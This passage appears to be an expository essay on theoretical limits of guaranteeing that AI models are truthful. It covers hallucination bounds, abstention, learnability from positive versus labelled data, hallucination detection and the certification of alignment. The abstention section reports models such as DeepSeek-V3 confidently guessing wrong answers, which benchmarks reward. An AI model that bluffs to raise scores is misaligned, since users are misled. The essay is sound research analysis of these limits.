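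A question's two programs can contain the assistant's own code. They can then simulate the assistant on that same question and print approximations that fit equal rates until it answers. If it recommends only the first treatment, they make the second slightly faster. Otherwise, they make the first slightly faster. If the assistant's program is in MATLAB, such a question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than that program. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that AI with human-like intelligence must be fallible, since people understand a problem regardless of its wording. But hardly anyone could answer a question that contains an AI system's entire code, so their standard of consistency is well above the human one.

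### Errors too rare to matter

Suzuki and colleagues accept that every model can have infinitely many errors, but argue that users may rarely encounter them. Suppose users ask question number i with probability 1/2^i. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth has infinitely many errors, yet the chance that a user asks one of those questions is less than one in a million.

A suitable training method can provably make the probability of an error as small as we like for any truth function, even an uncomputable one. The proof assumes that the training questions come from the same probability distribution as the users' questions, that every training answer is correct, and that there is enough data. To know in advance how much data is enough, we also need some information about how long users' questions tend to be.

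The proof uses rote memorisation: the model stores each training question with its answer and returns an empty string for anything else. This succeeds because, with enough data, nearly every question a user might ask has already occurred in training. For an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, the formula in the proof gives more than 10^30 examples. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can avoid exponential growth in the data required as questions get longer. They do not think that real models need so much data, because real language has regularities that a model can use. A proof that less data is enough would have to specify those regularities, which they consider difficult.

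The argument refutes the claim that diagonal theorems explain the errors users see. However, its own guarantee holds only on average, so rare but important questions may all get false answers, and it no longer applies once users start asking about new subjects. Even with one error per million answers, an assistant that answers a billion questions a day would give a thousand false answers daily.

### Calibration and hallucination

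Statistics explains some everyday errors better than computability does. Developers pretrain a model to predict text before they turn it into an assistant. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show that good prediction itself leads to false statements. They call a model calibrated if, for every probability z, the pieces of information it generates with probability about z make up the same share of its output as of real text.

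Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. Any training sample, however large, misses some facts of this kind that appear in other real text. Under an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the missing facts' share of future text is roughly the share of training facts that occur exactly once. About this share of a calibrated model's output must therefore be claims of this kind that were not in the training sample. The model cannot tell the right date for a missing birthday from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of these claims are false.

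Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that respond to prompts and may answer "I don't know". For facts without a pattern, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by N, w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. If there are 100 million training examples about birthdays, and a fifth of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, a perfectly calibrated model will give a wrong date at least 18 percent of the time.

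Unlike the diagonal theorems, Kalai and Vempala's result gives a rate of error and does not require choosing the truth to defeat the model. It holds for any learning method, computable or not, but it assumes that the model is calibrated. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding from it that hallucination is inevitable. They also find no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear repeatedly in training data, such as the titles of published articles, or facts that follow rules, such as sums.

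In their framework, as *Innovation* (2026) makes explicit, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce, and every other statement is false. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. This definition makes little difference for birthdays, where almost every unseen claim is false anyway, but it would matter for an assistant that draws correct new conclusions from what it has read.

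### Answering "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have only been pretrained. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know". This system is badly calibrated as a generator of text, because it produces "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text. It could still accurately estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. For example, it could give each possible birthday a probability of 1/365 and respond "I don't know" instead of guessing.

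Language models often guess when they don't know the answer. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it each time to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They partly blame the way developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only improve the score. They propose that each question include a confidence threshold t, with one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a loss of t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 percent sure.

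Xu and colleagues anticipated the reply that a model may abstain. They agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that if it answers any question outside its training data, that answer is wrong under some possible truth. This is correct if every truth function is possible. The calculator is safe because we rule out worlds in which 3 + 8 is not 11. A guarantee for an assistant that sometimes abstains therefore still depends on which worlds we count as possible, unless the assistant only repeats answers it has been given.

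Bastounis and colleagues show that an assistant can abstain and still give useful answers. For the treatment problem, they prove that an assistant exists that takes any wording and a time limit, and within that limit either gives a correct answer with a correct explanation or says "I don't know". It finds the answer under a long enough limit if the two rates differ, but says "I don't know" under every limit when the rates are equal. They also prove that the time limit is necessary, because without one the assistant would have to recognise which questions it will never solve, and no program can do this for all wordings.

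### The price of silence

An assistant that says "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, so how much a guarantee is worth depends on which questions the assistant must answer. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, calls this set of questions the assistant's coverage and shows that some coverage requirements that look modest are impossible to meet.

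If a consistent mathematical theory includes ordinary arithmetic, no computable assistant can say yes to every sentence the theory proves, say no to every sentence it refutes, and respond to all the others, even if it may respond to those by abstaining. Gödel's methods let us write an arithmetic sentence G that amounts to "the assistant does not say yes to G". If the assistant says yes to G, a proof in the theory can trace the computation and refute G, so the answer should have been no. If the assistant says no or abstains, the same method proves G, so the answer should have been yes.

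A program that searches for proofs and refutations would eventually answer every sentence that can be proved or refuted, but it would run forever on the rest. If we stop it after a fixed time and have it output "I don't know", it always responds but misses the sentences whose proofs or refutations take longer to find. Raising the limit lets it answer more of these sentences, but no fixed limit is long enough for all of them.

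The obstacle disappears for weaker theories such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. A program can answer every question in that theory correctly. Xu and colleagues note, however, that the time this takes can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the question, so a practical assistant would still have to abstain on some questions or risk errors.

Abstaining can make an assistant less useful even when computation is easy. In the one-falsehood example with labelled data, an assistant that follows the sceptical rule from the raven problem makes no errors. But in W0 it must stay silent about every statement it has not yet seen, even though all of them are true.

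### Which promise fails

The diagonal theorems show that no developer can keep a promise to answer every question, always correctly, whatever the truth may be. A developer can keep a promise that drops any one of these three conditions. An assistant that may abstain can avoid every falsehood, and one that may err can make errors rare under the assumptions of Suzuki and colleagues. An assistant that faces a small enough class of worlds can learn to answer everything correctly. The federal requirement that a model "shall be truthful" does not specify which questions the model must answer, so a vendor could satisfy its literal wording with an assistant that always says "I don't know".

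## Checking whether the data can settle the truth

A guarantee may be impossible to keep even if it covers only worlds that a computer could easily handle, because the learner can never tell from the data which of those worlds is the actual one. Gold studied this problem in 1967 and found that what can be learned depends heavily on whether the learner sees falsehoods marked as false or sees only truths.

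### Gold's results

Gold treated a language as a set of sentences and asked whether a learner who receives examples can settle on the right set. The sentences can be any statements, so his results also cover a learner who is trying to find out which statements are true. Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, summarises them for computable learners:

- From labelled data, a learner can identify the actual world if the class contains every world whose truths a primitive recursive program can tell from its falsehoods. It cannot if the class contains every world for which any program at all can do this.
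- From positive data, a learner can identify the actual world if the class contains all worlds with finitely many truths. It cannot if we add even one world with infinitely many.

With labelled data, the learner can conjecture the first world on a list that agrees with every label so far. Any wrong world listed before the actual one disagrees with it about some statement, and the label of that statement eventually arrives and rules the wrong world out. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this works for every class whose worlds we can number, if computing power is unlimited. The limit in Gold's first result therefore comes from computation, as in Putnam's argument.

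With positive data, the same rule can get stuck on a world that is too large. If the learner conjectures that s1 to s10 are true when only s1 to s9 are, everything it receives will agree with its conjecture. If every possible world has finitely many truths, the learner can avoid this by conjecturing that only the statements it has received so far are true. But that rule never gives the right answer in a world with infinitely many truths. Lange and colleagues call Gold's result disappointing because it rules out learning many well-known classes from positive data, including the class of all languages that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

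Gold also found an exception for streams of truths produced by a primitive recursive program. A learner can search for that program and describe the actual world as "whatever this program puts out". This works for every world whose truths some program can list. But with such a description, the learner may still not know whether s3 is true, because the program might put out s3 later. The exception disappears if we require a description that decides every statement.

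### Why every learner fails on the one-falsehood example

Suppose someone offers us a learner that is meant to identify the actual world in the one-falsehood example from positive data. We can construct a stream on which it fails:

1. We show the statements in order until the learner conjectures W0, the world where all of them are true. It must do so eventually, because if we went on like this forever, W0 would be the actual world.
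2. We withhold the next statement, say s8, and continue with s9, s10 and so on until the learner conjectures W8. It must do this too, because if we withheld s8 forever, W8 would be the actual world.
3. We show s8 and go back to step 1 with the statements that have not yet appeared.

We eventually show every statement we withhold, so W0 is the actual world. But the learner abandons W0 infinitely often, so it never settles on an answer.

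For example, suppose a learner conjectures W0 by default, but if a statement is still missing after the next ten have arrived, it conjectures that the missing statement is false. We show it s1, withhold s2, and show s3 through s12, so it conjectures W2. We then show s2, withhold s13, and show s14 through s23, so it conjectures W13. The same construction works, but takes longer, if the learner waits for a thousand statements or doubles its waiting time after every false alarm.

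The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children get around Gold's theorem by noticing which sentences they never hear. Johnson replies that the theorem covers every possible learner, including those that treat a sentence's absence as evidence. The proof would also still work if each item of data came with a full description of its meaning and context, as long as the items were all compatible with the larger world.

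Unlike Putnam's argument, this proof holds even for a learner with unlimited computing power. It relies on a stream designed to mislead the learner, but random data are in general no easier to learn from. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, report that learners can identify exactly the same classes when the truths arrive as independent random draws. The learner does not know the probabilities of the draws, and a true statement may be so rare that its absence is little evidence that it is false.

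Knowing something about those probabilities would change the conclusion. Suppose we know that each true statement sn has a chance of at least 1/2^n of appearing in any draw. After N draws, the learner can check only the statements numbered below half the base-2 logarithm of N (s1 to s9 after a million draws) and conjecture W0 unless one of them is missing. A true statement in this range is so unlikely to be missing that, with probability 1, the learner makes only finitely many errors.

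### Angluin's condition

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which positive data are enough. A *tell-tale* for a world is a finite set of its truths that no smaller world in the class also contains. If we write each world as the set of its truths, T is a tell-tale for W when T is a finite subset of W and no world W′ in the class satisfies

T ⊆ W′ ⊊ W.

A learner can identify the actual world from positive data if and only if every world in the class has a tell-tale.

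In the one-falsehood example, W0 has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its statements has a highest-numbered member sn, and the world where only s(n+1) is false contains the whole set but is smaller than W0. For every other world Wi, any single truth is a tell-tale, because the class contains no world smaller than Wi.

Lange and colleagues explain why tell-tales are necessary. If a learner identifies W, there must be some finite stretch of W's truths after which no further truths of W would change its guess. Otherwise, we could keep extending the stream to make the learner change its guess infinitely often. The statements in that stretch form a tell-tale, because if a smaller world contained them all, we could continue the stream with that world's truths, and the learner would wrongly keep guessing W.

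Tell-tales are also sufficient if computing power is unlimited. The learner goes through a list of the worlds and conjectures the first one that contains everything seen so far and whose tell-tale has fully appeared in the data. If it settles on W, the actual world lies within W and contains W's tell-tale. By the definition of a tell-tale, no world smaller than W can do both, so the actual world is W. A computable learner also needs a program that can list the members of each tell-tale, though the program need not indicate when the list is complete. *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data* (2026) points out that even non-computable learners need tell-tales.

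A computable learner may have to conjecture worlds that are too large before it reaches the right one. Lange and colleagues describe a class that a computable learner can identify only if it sometimes gives up a conjecture that the data have not contradicted. An assistant that follows such a method will at times count falsehoods as true, and it cannot detect the error from the true statements it reads.

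Angluin's condition also shows that learnability can depend on a single world. If we remove W0, so that exactly one statement is false, every remaining world has a tell-tale. The learner can then conjecture that the false statement is the lowest-numbered one that hasn't yet appeared. In W3, it settles on the right answer once s1 and s2 have arrived. But if W0 is the actual world after all, this learner will keep conjecturing that one true statement after another is false, without ever settling. Positive data could never reveal that excluding W0 was a mistake, because every finite sequence of truths from W0 also fits infinitely many of the other worlds.

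### A class that positive data can settle

A class can be infinite, with worlds nested inside one another, and still be easy to learn from positive data. Suppose that every ith lamp in an endless row works and the others do not, but we don't know i. If i is 6, the working lamps are numbers 6, 12, 18 and so on. The learner sees the numbers of working lamps in any order and guesses the greatest common divisor of those it has seen:

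| Working lamp shown | Greatest common divisor so far |
|---|---|
| 24 | 24 |
| 36 | 12 |
| 60 | 12 |
| 30 | 6 |
| 18 | 6 |

The guess is always a multiple of the true i, and it equals i at the latest when lamp i itself appears. After that, it never changes. (Every earlier change at least halves the guess, so there can be only finitely many.)

The number i alone is a tell-tale for the world with spacing i. Any other world in which lamp i works has a smaller spacing that divides i, so all the multiples of i work there too and that world is larger. Angluin also proved that a learner can identify the actual world from positive data if a program can list and check the worlds in the class and each statement is true in only finitely many of them. This class passes that simpler test. Lamp 24, for example, works in only eight worlds because 24 has eight divisors. The one-falsehood example fails the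 test because every statement is true in infinitely many of its worlds.

The learner's interim errors are also harmless for an assistant that only reports which lamps work. While the learner guesses 12, it wrongly classifies lamp 30 as broken, but every lamp it classifies as working does work.

### Kelly's theorem and background assumptions

If we allow every possible pattern of true and false statements, a learner cannot always identify the actual world, even from labelled data. The learner makes one conjecture for each finite stretch of data. We can number those stretches 1, 2, 3 and so on, so we can number its conjectures too. Georg Cantor proved that the infinite patterns cannot all be numbered this way, so the learner never conjectures some of them.

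Gold's and Angluin's results, together with this argument, give the following verdicts for a learner with unlimited computing power.

| What the learner knows in advance | Positive data enough? | Labelled data enough? |
|---|---|---|
| exactly one statement is false | yes | yes |
| at most one statement is false | no | yes |
| the true statements are the multiples of some number | yes | yes |
| finitely many statements are true | yes | yes |
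| finitely many statements are true, or all are | no | yes |
| nothing | no | no |

A learner that cannot identify the whole world may still be able to answer a narrower question about it. The philosopher Kevin Kelly proved when this is possible (his theorem is in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on formal learning theory). The possible answers are a finite or countable set of hypotheses, exactly one of which is correct in each world. A hypothesis is refutable if, whenever it is false, finitely many observations eventually disprove it. A learner can settle on the correct hypothesis if and only if each hypothesis is equivalent to a countable disjunction of refutable ones, "R1 or R2 or R3 ...".

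This is sufficient because the learner can put the parts of all the hypotheses on a single list and conjecture the hypothesis containing the first part that the data have not yet refuted. Some part of the correct hypothesis is true, so the data will never refute it, and they will eventually refute every false part above it. For example, with complete, labelled data, "some statement is false" is not refutable, but it is equivalent to "s1 is false, or s2 is false, or ...", and refuting any one of these parts takes only one observation.

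In the encyclopedia's example, an observer knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of observed swans can refute either hypothesis. But the first is equivalent to "at most one swan is black, or at most two are, or ...", and a finite number of observed swans can refute each of these parts. One successful method is to change the conjecture whenever more than 70 percent of the swans seen so far have the other colour.

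Suppose the observer knows nothing in advance and asks whether the number of black swans is finite or infinite. We can show her white swans until she conjectures "finite", then show a black one, and repeat. She will see infinitely many black swans but keep returning to "finite". The same hypothesis, "only finitely many swans are black", is learnable in the first problem because the background assumption there excludes worlds in which both colours keep appearing.

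Whether a hypothesis is refutable depends on which alternatives we have already ruled out. A developer who says the data will settle a question may therefore be relying largely on assumptions made before collecting any data.

### When the truth may lie outside the class

In *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026) drop the assumption that the actual world belongs to the class. The data can be random draws from any source, and the learner must find the world in the class that best fits the data. A world's error is the probability that the next item is not true in that world.

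If some world in the class achieves the lowest error, their learner finds a world with that error quickly. The probability that it fails after n items is at most

2f × exp(−n/(2f²)),

where f is the number of worlds the learner considers, which must grow without limit as n does. With ten worlds and 10,000 items, this comes to about 4 × 10^(−21). However, the bound applies only once n is large enough, and how large depends on the unknown source. There are also classes whose worlds can get ever closer to the lowest error without any of them reaching it, and then progress can be arbitrarily slow.

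The fast result holds even for classes that violate Angluin's condition, but its measure of error has two features that are unacceptable in a guarantee of truthfulness. First, it penalises a world for leaving out statements that occur in the data but not for including falsehoods. In the one-falsehood example, a learner can therefore get a perfect score in every world by always conjecturing W0. Second, if the source keeps repeating a popular misconception, the measure favours worlds that count it as true.

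Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju recognise that a learner can meet this goal trivially, so they study a stricter one, in which no equally good world in the class may be smaller than the learner's choice. Their learner also meets this goal quickly, provided that at least one of the best worlds has a tell-tale whose statements can all occur in the data. If the source matches a world in the class, the stricter goal is the same as ordinary identification, so there is still no learner that can meet it in the one-falsehood example.

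False items can also make a learnable class unlearnable. Li and colleagues consider the class of worlds in which exactly one statement is false. A learner can identify the true world in this class from positive data. If the stream may contain one false item, no learner succeeds, because a stream that lists every statement is then permitted in every world.

Another kind of data consists of pairs of statements, one true and one false, without any indication of which is which. If exactly one statement in the world is false, every correct pair includes it. A learner can then find it by counting how many pairs leave out each statement, despite any finite number of wrong pairs. Contradictions between sources might therefore be useful evidence, but pairs can also be worse than positive data. Suppose that either the odd-numbered statements are true and the even-numbered ones false, or the reverse.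 A single true statement shows which world is the actual one, while the pairs s1 and s2, s3 and s4, and so on fit both. If the number of wrong pairs may grow without limit, however slowly, pairs can no longer distinguish any two worlds with certainty.

### Limits on privacy and memory

Text about people raises privacy concerns. A common formal safeguard, *differential privacy*, requires that changing one item in the data alter the probability of any sequence of outputs by at most a fixed factor. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that no learner can both meet this requirement and identify the actual world if the class contains two worlds that share infinitely many truths, where one has only finitely many truths that the other lacks.

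This rules out the multiples class, since the multiples of 4 all lie within the multiples of 2. An ordinary learner that has seen only multiples of 4 corrects itself as soon as a 2 or a 6 arrives. A private learner can react only slightly to any one item, so an adversary can space such numbers out widely enough to cause infinitely many errors. The class with exactly one false statement is ruled out as well.

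With independent random draws, the informative items keep appearing at a steady rate, and Angluin's condition is again necessary and sufficient. Private learning is therefore one case where random data are easier to learn from than the worst possible stream.

A learner with limited memory can fail even when there are only three possible worlds. In an example from *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026), the three possible truths are the multiples of 3 together with 1, with 2, or with both. A learner that remembers only its current conjecture fails because it has to distinguish four situations (it has seen neither 1 nor 2, only 1, only 2, or both) but has only three conjectures with which to record them. A language model can store much more than its current answer, so the example matters less for models than for the theory, where "any learner" usually means one with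 perfect memory.

### Text presumed true

An assistant trained mainly on text presumed true is in roughly the position of a learner with positive data. However, text can contain denials. If "s3 is false" is itself a statement on the list, and the stream eventually includes every truth, then positive data contain the same information as labelled data. But people mostly deny falsehoods that someone has already asserted. Almost none of the false claims an assistant could make up, such as a wrong birthday for an obscure person, are denied in any text.

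If the class of worlds fails Angluin's condition under these circumstances, the developer cannot guarantee that the assistant will eventually know which statements are true, even with a larger model or more text of the same kind. In the one-falsehood example, an assistant that believes every statement until someone contradicts it may hold one false belief forever, while one that treats silence as evidence against a statement may never stop doubting true statements. Either assistant could still make many true statements, since that does not require identifying the world.

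Johnson warns against drawing practical conclusions from such results too quickly. Children learn their language, by one estimate after about 4.3 million sentences, because they need to succeed only approximately and in normal surroundings. He compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits every calculator in principle but doesn't affect their ordinary use. The comparison is fair for an assistant that only has to be right most of the time, but it is less reassuring for a guarantee of truthfulness, because an approximate learner may miss a rare falsehood that no text contradicts.

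Passing the check is not enough for practical purposes. Johnson points out that a learner that must finish after a fixed number of items cannot distinguish two worlds that share even one truth, because the data stream may repeat that truth until the deadline.

Developers also train assistants on human feedback, which can supply the missing labels, but only for statements the raters can judge. If raters can check only the even-numbered statements in the one-falsehood example, the original problem remains for the odd-numbered ones, and no learner can solve it from positive data.

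## Checking whether anyone could tell that the assistant has become reliable

Even if the data are certain to lead a learner to the truth, its users may never find out that it has reached the truth. A buyer needs to know when to start relying on an assistant, so we should ask what evidence could show that a guarantee has been met.

### Certificates and alarms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a claim *verifiable* if finitely many observations will eventually prove it whenever it is true, *refutable* if finitely many observations will eventually disprove it whenever it is false, and *decidable* if it is both. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable but not refutable, "all ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable, and "the first raven is black" is decidable.

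*The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (Kelly and Schulte, 1995) describes the same ideas using a test method that reads the data and outputs "true", "false" or "no verdict yet". To refute a claim with certainty, the method must withhold its verdict until it outputs "false", and it must output "false" exactly when the claim is false. It must also succeed on every possible data stream. A method that decides a claim *in the limit* only has to settle on the right verdict eventually.

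With labelled data, the truth of any single output is decidable, because its label eventually arrives. But the claim "this assistant will state no more falsehoods" covers infinitely many outputs. If the claim is false, the label of one false output will disprove it. If it is true, the labels alone can never prove it, because any finite number of them leaves some outputs unchecked.

In the one-falsehood example, suppose an assistant asserts every statement except those already labelled false. In W0, even a million "true" labels do not rule out that the next statement is false. In W3, once s3 arrives labelled "false", the user knows that the assistant will never state a falsehood again, because the class allows only one. The user can therefore be certain that the assistant has become reliable only in worlds that contain a falsehood.

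Identification in the limit supports only a weaker claim, that the assistant will eventually stop stating falsehoods. This claim can be neither verified nor refuted, since any run of true or false outputs may end, however long it has lasted. If a vendor promises only that an assistant will eventually become truthful, no evidence could therefore show that the promise has been broken. The claim does allow what Kelly and Schulte call verification in the limit. A test can return "false" whenever a newly labelled output is false, and "true" otherwise. Its verdict will settle on "true" if the claim is true and keep returning to "false" if it is not.

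### The detection game

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask when a program could reliably judge whether an assistant states falsehoods. They describe a game between a detector and an adversary. The adversary picks a world from a countable class, an order for presenting the statements that are true in that world, and a set G of everything the assistant would output. G can be any set of statements.

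At each step, the detector receives one more true statement. It can then make finitely many queries, each checking either whether a given statement is true in a given world of the class or whether a given statement belongs to G. Finally, it outputs a verdict on whether G contains a falsehood. The detector succeeds in the limit if all its verdicts are correct from some step onwards.

The game has no prompts, no errors in the data and no limit on computing power. Karbasi and colleagues chose these simplifications so that an impossibility result would also apply to harder, more realistic settings. A positive result in the game may not carry over to practice, because the game is easier.

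The paper's main theorem is that a detector can succeed for every world in the class, every order and every G if and only if a learner can identify the actual world from positive data. By Angluin's condition, this requires every world to have a tell-tale.

If a learner can identify the world, we can use it to build a detector. At step t, the detector checks the first t statements on a list of all statements against the world the learner currently conjectures. It flags the assistant if any of them belongs to G but is false in that world. Once the learner has settled on the actual world, the detector never flags a truthful assistant again, and it flags an untruthful one at every step once the statements checked include a falsehood in G.

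To build a learner from a detector, we imagine, for each world on a list, an assistant that asserts exactly the statements true in that world. We use the detector to check whether this assistant states falsehoods. At step t, the learner considers the first t worlds on the list and conjectures the first one that fits the data and whose assistant passes this check.

Suppose the actual world is W. The learner rules out any world in which some truth of W is false once that truth arrives. A world that contains all of W's truths and some further statements never conflicts with the data, but its imaginary assistant asserts things that are false in W, so the detector eventually flags it. W passes both tests. Only finitely many worlds come before W on the list, so the learner settles on W.

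The theorem rules out a detector for the one-falsehood example with positive data. A direct proof uses an assistant that asserts every statement, which is truthful only in W0, and the same kind of stream that defeats every learner. Whenever the detector clears the assistant, we withhold the next statement until the detector flags the assistant, and then show that statement. The actual world is W0, yet the detector raises infinitely many false alarms.

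With labelled data, Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for every countable class. Their detector clears the assistant until a statement labelled "false" belongs to G, and flags it from then on. If G contains a falsehood, its label eventually arrives. In the one-falsehood example, suppose the assistant asserts every statement. The detector flags it in W3 when the label of s3 arrives, and never flags it in W0.

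This detector doesn't use the class of worlds, so it works even if every pattern of true and false statements is possible. No learner can identify the world then, even from labelled data. Detection is therefore easier than identification when the data are labelled, although the two are equally hard when the data are only positive.

The theorem about positive data requires a detector that works for every G, and some assistants are much easier to check. If an assistant only ever asserts s1 to s10, positive data prove it truthful as soon as all ten have appeared. If s3 is false, though, we will wait for it forever without learning whether it is false or just late. For the one-falsehood example, the possibilities are:

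| What the assistant asserts | Positive data | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| s1 to s10 only | certificate but no alarm | certificate and alarm |
| every statement | neither | alarm but no certificate |

A user could also settle for a shortlist of guesses. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) allows the learner several guesses at once and requires only that, from some point on, one of them be right. Two guesses are enough for the one-falsehood example. The learner guesses W0 and the world in which the lowest-numbered statement that has not yet appeared is false. If up to two statements may be false, two guesses are not enough, but three are.

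The shortlist reduces the doubt to one statement at a time, without showing which guess is right. An expert could check that statement. In W3, the expert would be asked about s3 once s1 and s2 had appeared, and the answer would resolve the doubt.

### A mistaken example

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the class in which the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number. They wrongly state that no detector exists for this class. As Kleinberg and Wei (2025) point out in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, the greatest common divisor identifies the world, just as in the example of the evenly spaced lamps. The theorem therefore implies that a detector exists.

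They correctly observe that the world in which every number is in the set fits all possible data. A learner that only discards worlds the data contradict can therefore never rule that world out, but taking the greatest common divisor of the data also chooses among the worlds that remain.

We can turn this learner into a detector that flags an assistant if it asserts a number that is not a multiple of the current divisor. Suppose the actual world is the even numbers, one assistant asserts the multiples of 4 and another the multiples of 3, and the detector knows both rules:

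| Number shown | Greatest common divisor so far | Assistant asserting multiples of 4 | Assistant asserting multiples of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | flagged | flagged |
| 20 | 4 | cleared | flagged |
| 6 | 2 | cleared | flagged |

The first flag on the multiples of 4 is a false alarm. But when the detector clears an assistant, that proves the assistant is truthful, because every multiple of the current divisor is certain to be in the actual set. A flag never proves an error, since the data always fit the world that includes every number. For this class, positive data can therefore prove that an assistant is truthful but not that it is wrong, the reverse of what labelled data can usually prove.

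Kleinberg and Wei also show how much can depend on a single statement. Neither identification nor detection is possible from positive data in the one-falsehood example, but both become possible if we add a statement that is true only in W0, such as "an inspector has found every lamp working". The learner conjectures that the lowest-numbered missing statement is false until the inspector's statement appears, which proves W0.

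### Labels from human raters

Karbasi and colleagues see their results as theoretical support for training assistants on human feedback, and describe explicit negative examples as "fundamentally necessary" for detection. The multiples class shows that negative examples are not always necessary. Whether human feedback is sufficient depends on the labelled-data theorem's assumptions that every label is correct and that every statement eventually gets one.

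Real labels contain errors. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 answers from three language models to 300 questions, and one annotator marked each answer as hallucinated or not. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given how often the models hallucinated, this implies that the annotators disagreed on roughly one answer in ten.

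Automated labels agreed with the human labels substantially less. Many automated methods compare an answer with a short reference answer and count anything the reference does not support as a hallucination, so they penalise correct answers that add a true detail. When Valjakka and colleagues told the AI judge to look for factual errors instead, agreement with the human labels improved for most combinations of judge and answering model.

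If a rater marks even one true statement as false, the detector of Karbasi and colleagues will permanently flag a truthful assistant that asserts it. They leave open whether detection is still possible with noisy negative examples.

In one simple case, where raters label every statement again and again and only finitely many of all these labels are wrong, a detector that goes by the majority of labels for each statement will eventually be right. However, a single "false" label no longer proves that a statement is false, so the user can't be sure that the assistant has made a mistake, just as they can't be sure that it has become reliable. If we know that at most five labels are wrong, six "false" labels on the same statement prove that it is false, but without a known limit no number is enough. If the raters share a misconception, they will keep giving the same wrong label, and the majority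 will be wrong too.

Li and colleagues find similar effects for pairs of statements in which exactly one is true. Some classes are learnable under any known limit on the number of wrong pairs but not when the limit is unknown. They also note that a learner that counts conflicting pairs can fail if the same wrong pair keeps recurring, unless it counts each distinct pair only once. An assistant's developers should likewise not treat copies of one mistaken judgement as independent evidence.

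The assumption that every statement eventually gets labeled is even less realistic, since raters can judge only some of them. The alarm does not go off for the rest, whether or not they are true.

Feedback training also differs from the theorem because G is fixed in the theorem, whereas developers use feedback to change the assistant, which gives them a new G to check. They can compare the new version with all the old labels at once, but passing this test is weak evidence of reliability if they trained the assistant on those labels.

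### Inspecting the program

Instead of waiting for labels, we could try to prove from an assistant's program that it will never state a falsehood. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a general limit on such proofs. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it and others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has the property.

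No program can judge the truthfulness of every assistant. This follows from Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually finishes. For any program P, we can build an assistant that answers question number n by running P for n steps. The assistant states that 1 + 1 = 2 if P has not finished by then, and that 1 + 1 = 3 if it has. This assistant is truthful if and only if P never finishes, so a program that could judge every assistant could also solve Turing's problem.

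Here, too, asking the assistant one question after another will eventually reveal any false answer it gives, but no general method can confirm in every case that there is none. Kelly and Schulte define verification and refutation for programs exactly as they do for data. In this case the facts are known, and the only uncertainty is what the program will do.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that certification faces a second, independent obstacle. Agarwal considers any formally specified standard that a system must meet on all inputs, which could include truthfulness, and three desirable properties of a verifier:

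- soundness: it never certifies a system that fails the standard;
- completeness: it certifies every system that meets the standard;
- tractability: its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size.

According to Agarwal, a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three.

Part of the argument is about computation. Rice's theorem applies to architectures that can run any program, but Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models can't, because they have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision. In principle, we could check such a model by trying every input, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens. For these models, Agarwal relies on the result that verifying even simple neural networks is NP-hard. This means that no method is fast on all of them unless a widely believed conjecture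 is false, though a particular network may still be easy to verify.

A verifier may also lack the evidence to tell a system that meets the standard from one that doesn't. In Agarwal's example, a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold. The system meets the standard if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that tests no inputs in that range cannot distinguish them. To stay sound, it must reject both, even though the first meets the standard. More tests narrow the gaps between tested inputs, but some gaps always remain.

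This argument is flawed because Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but the proof assumes that the verifier only tests inputs. A verifier that receives the threshold can read whether it is at most 0.05. The obstacle therefore applies to someone who can only question the system from outside, but not to someone who can inspect it. A federal agency that buys an assistant under Vought's rules can only question it from outside, because the vendor has to supply documents but not the model's internal parameters.

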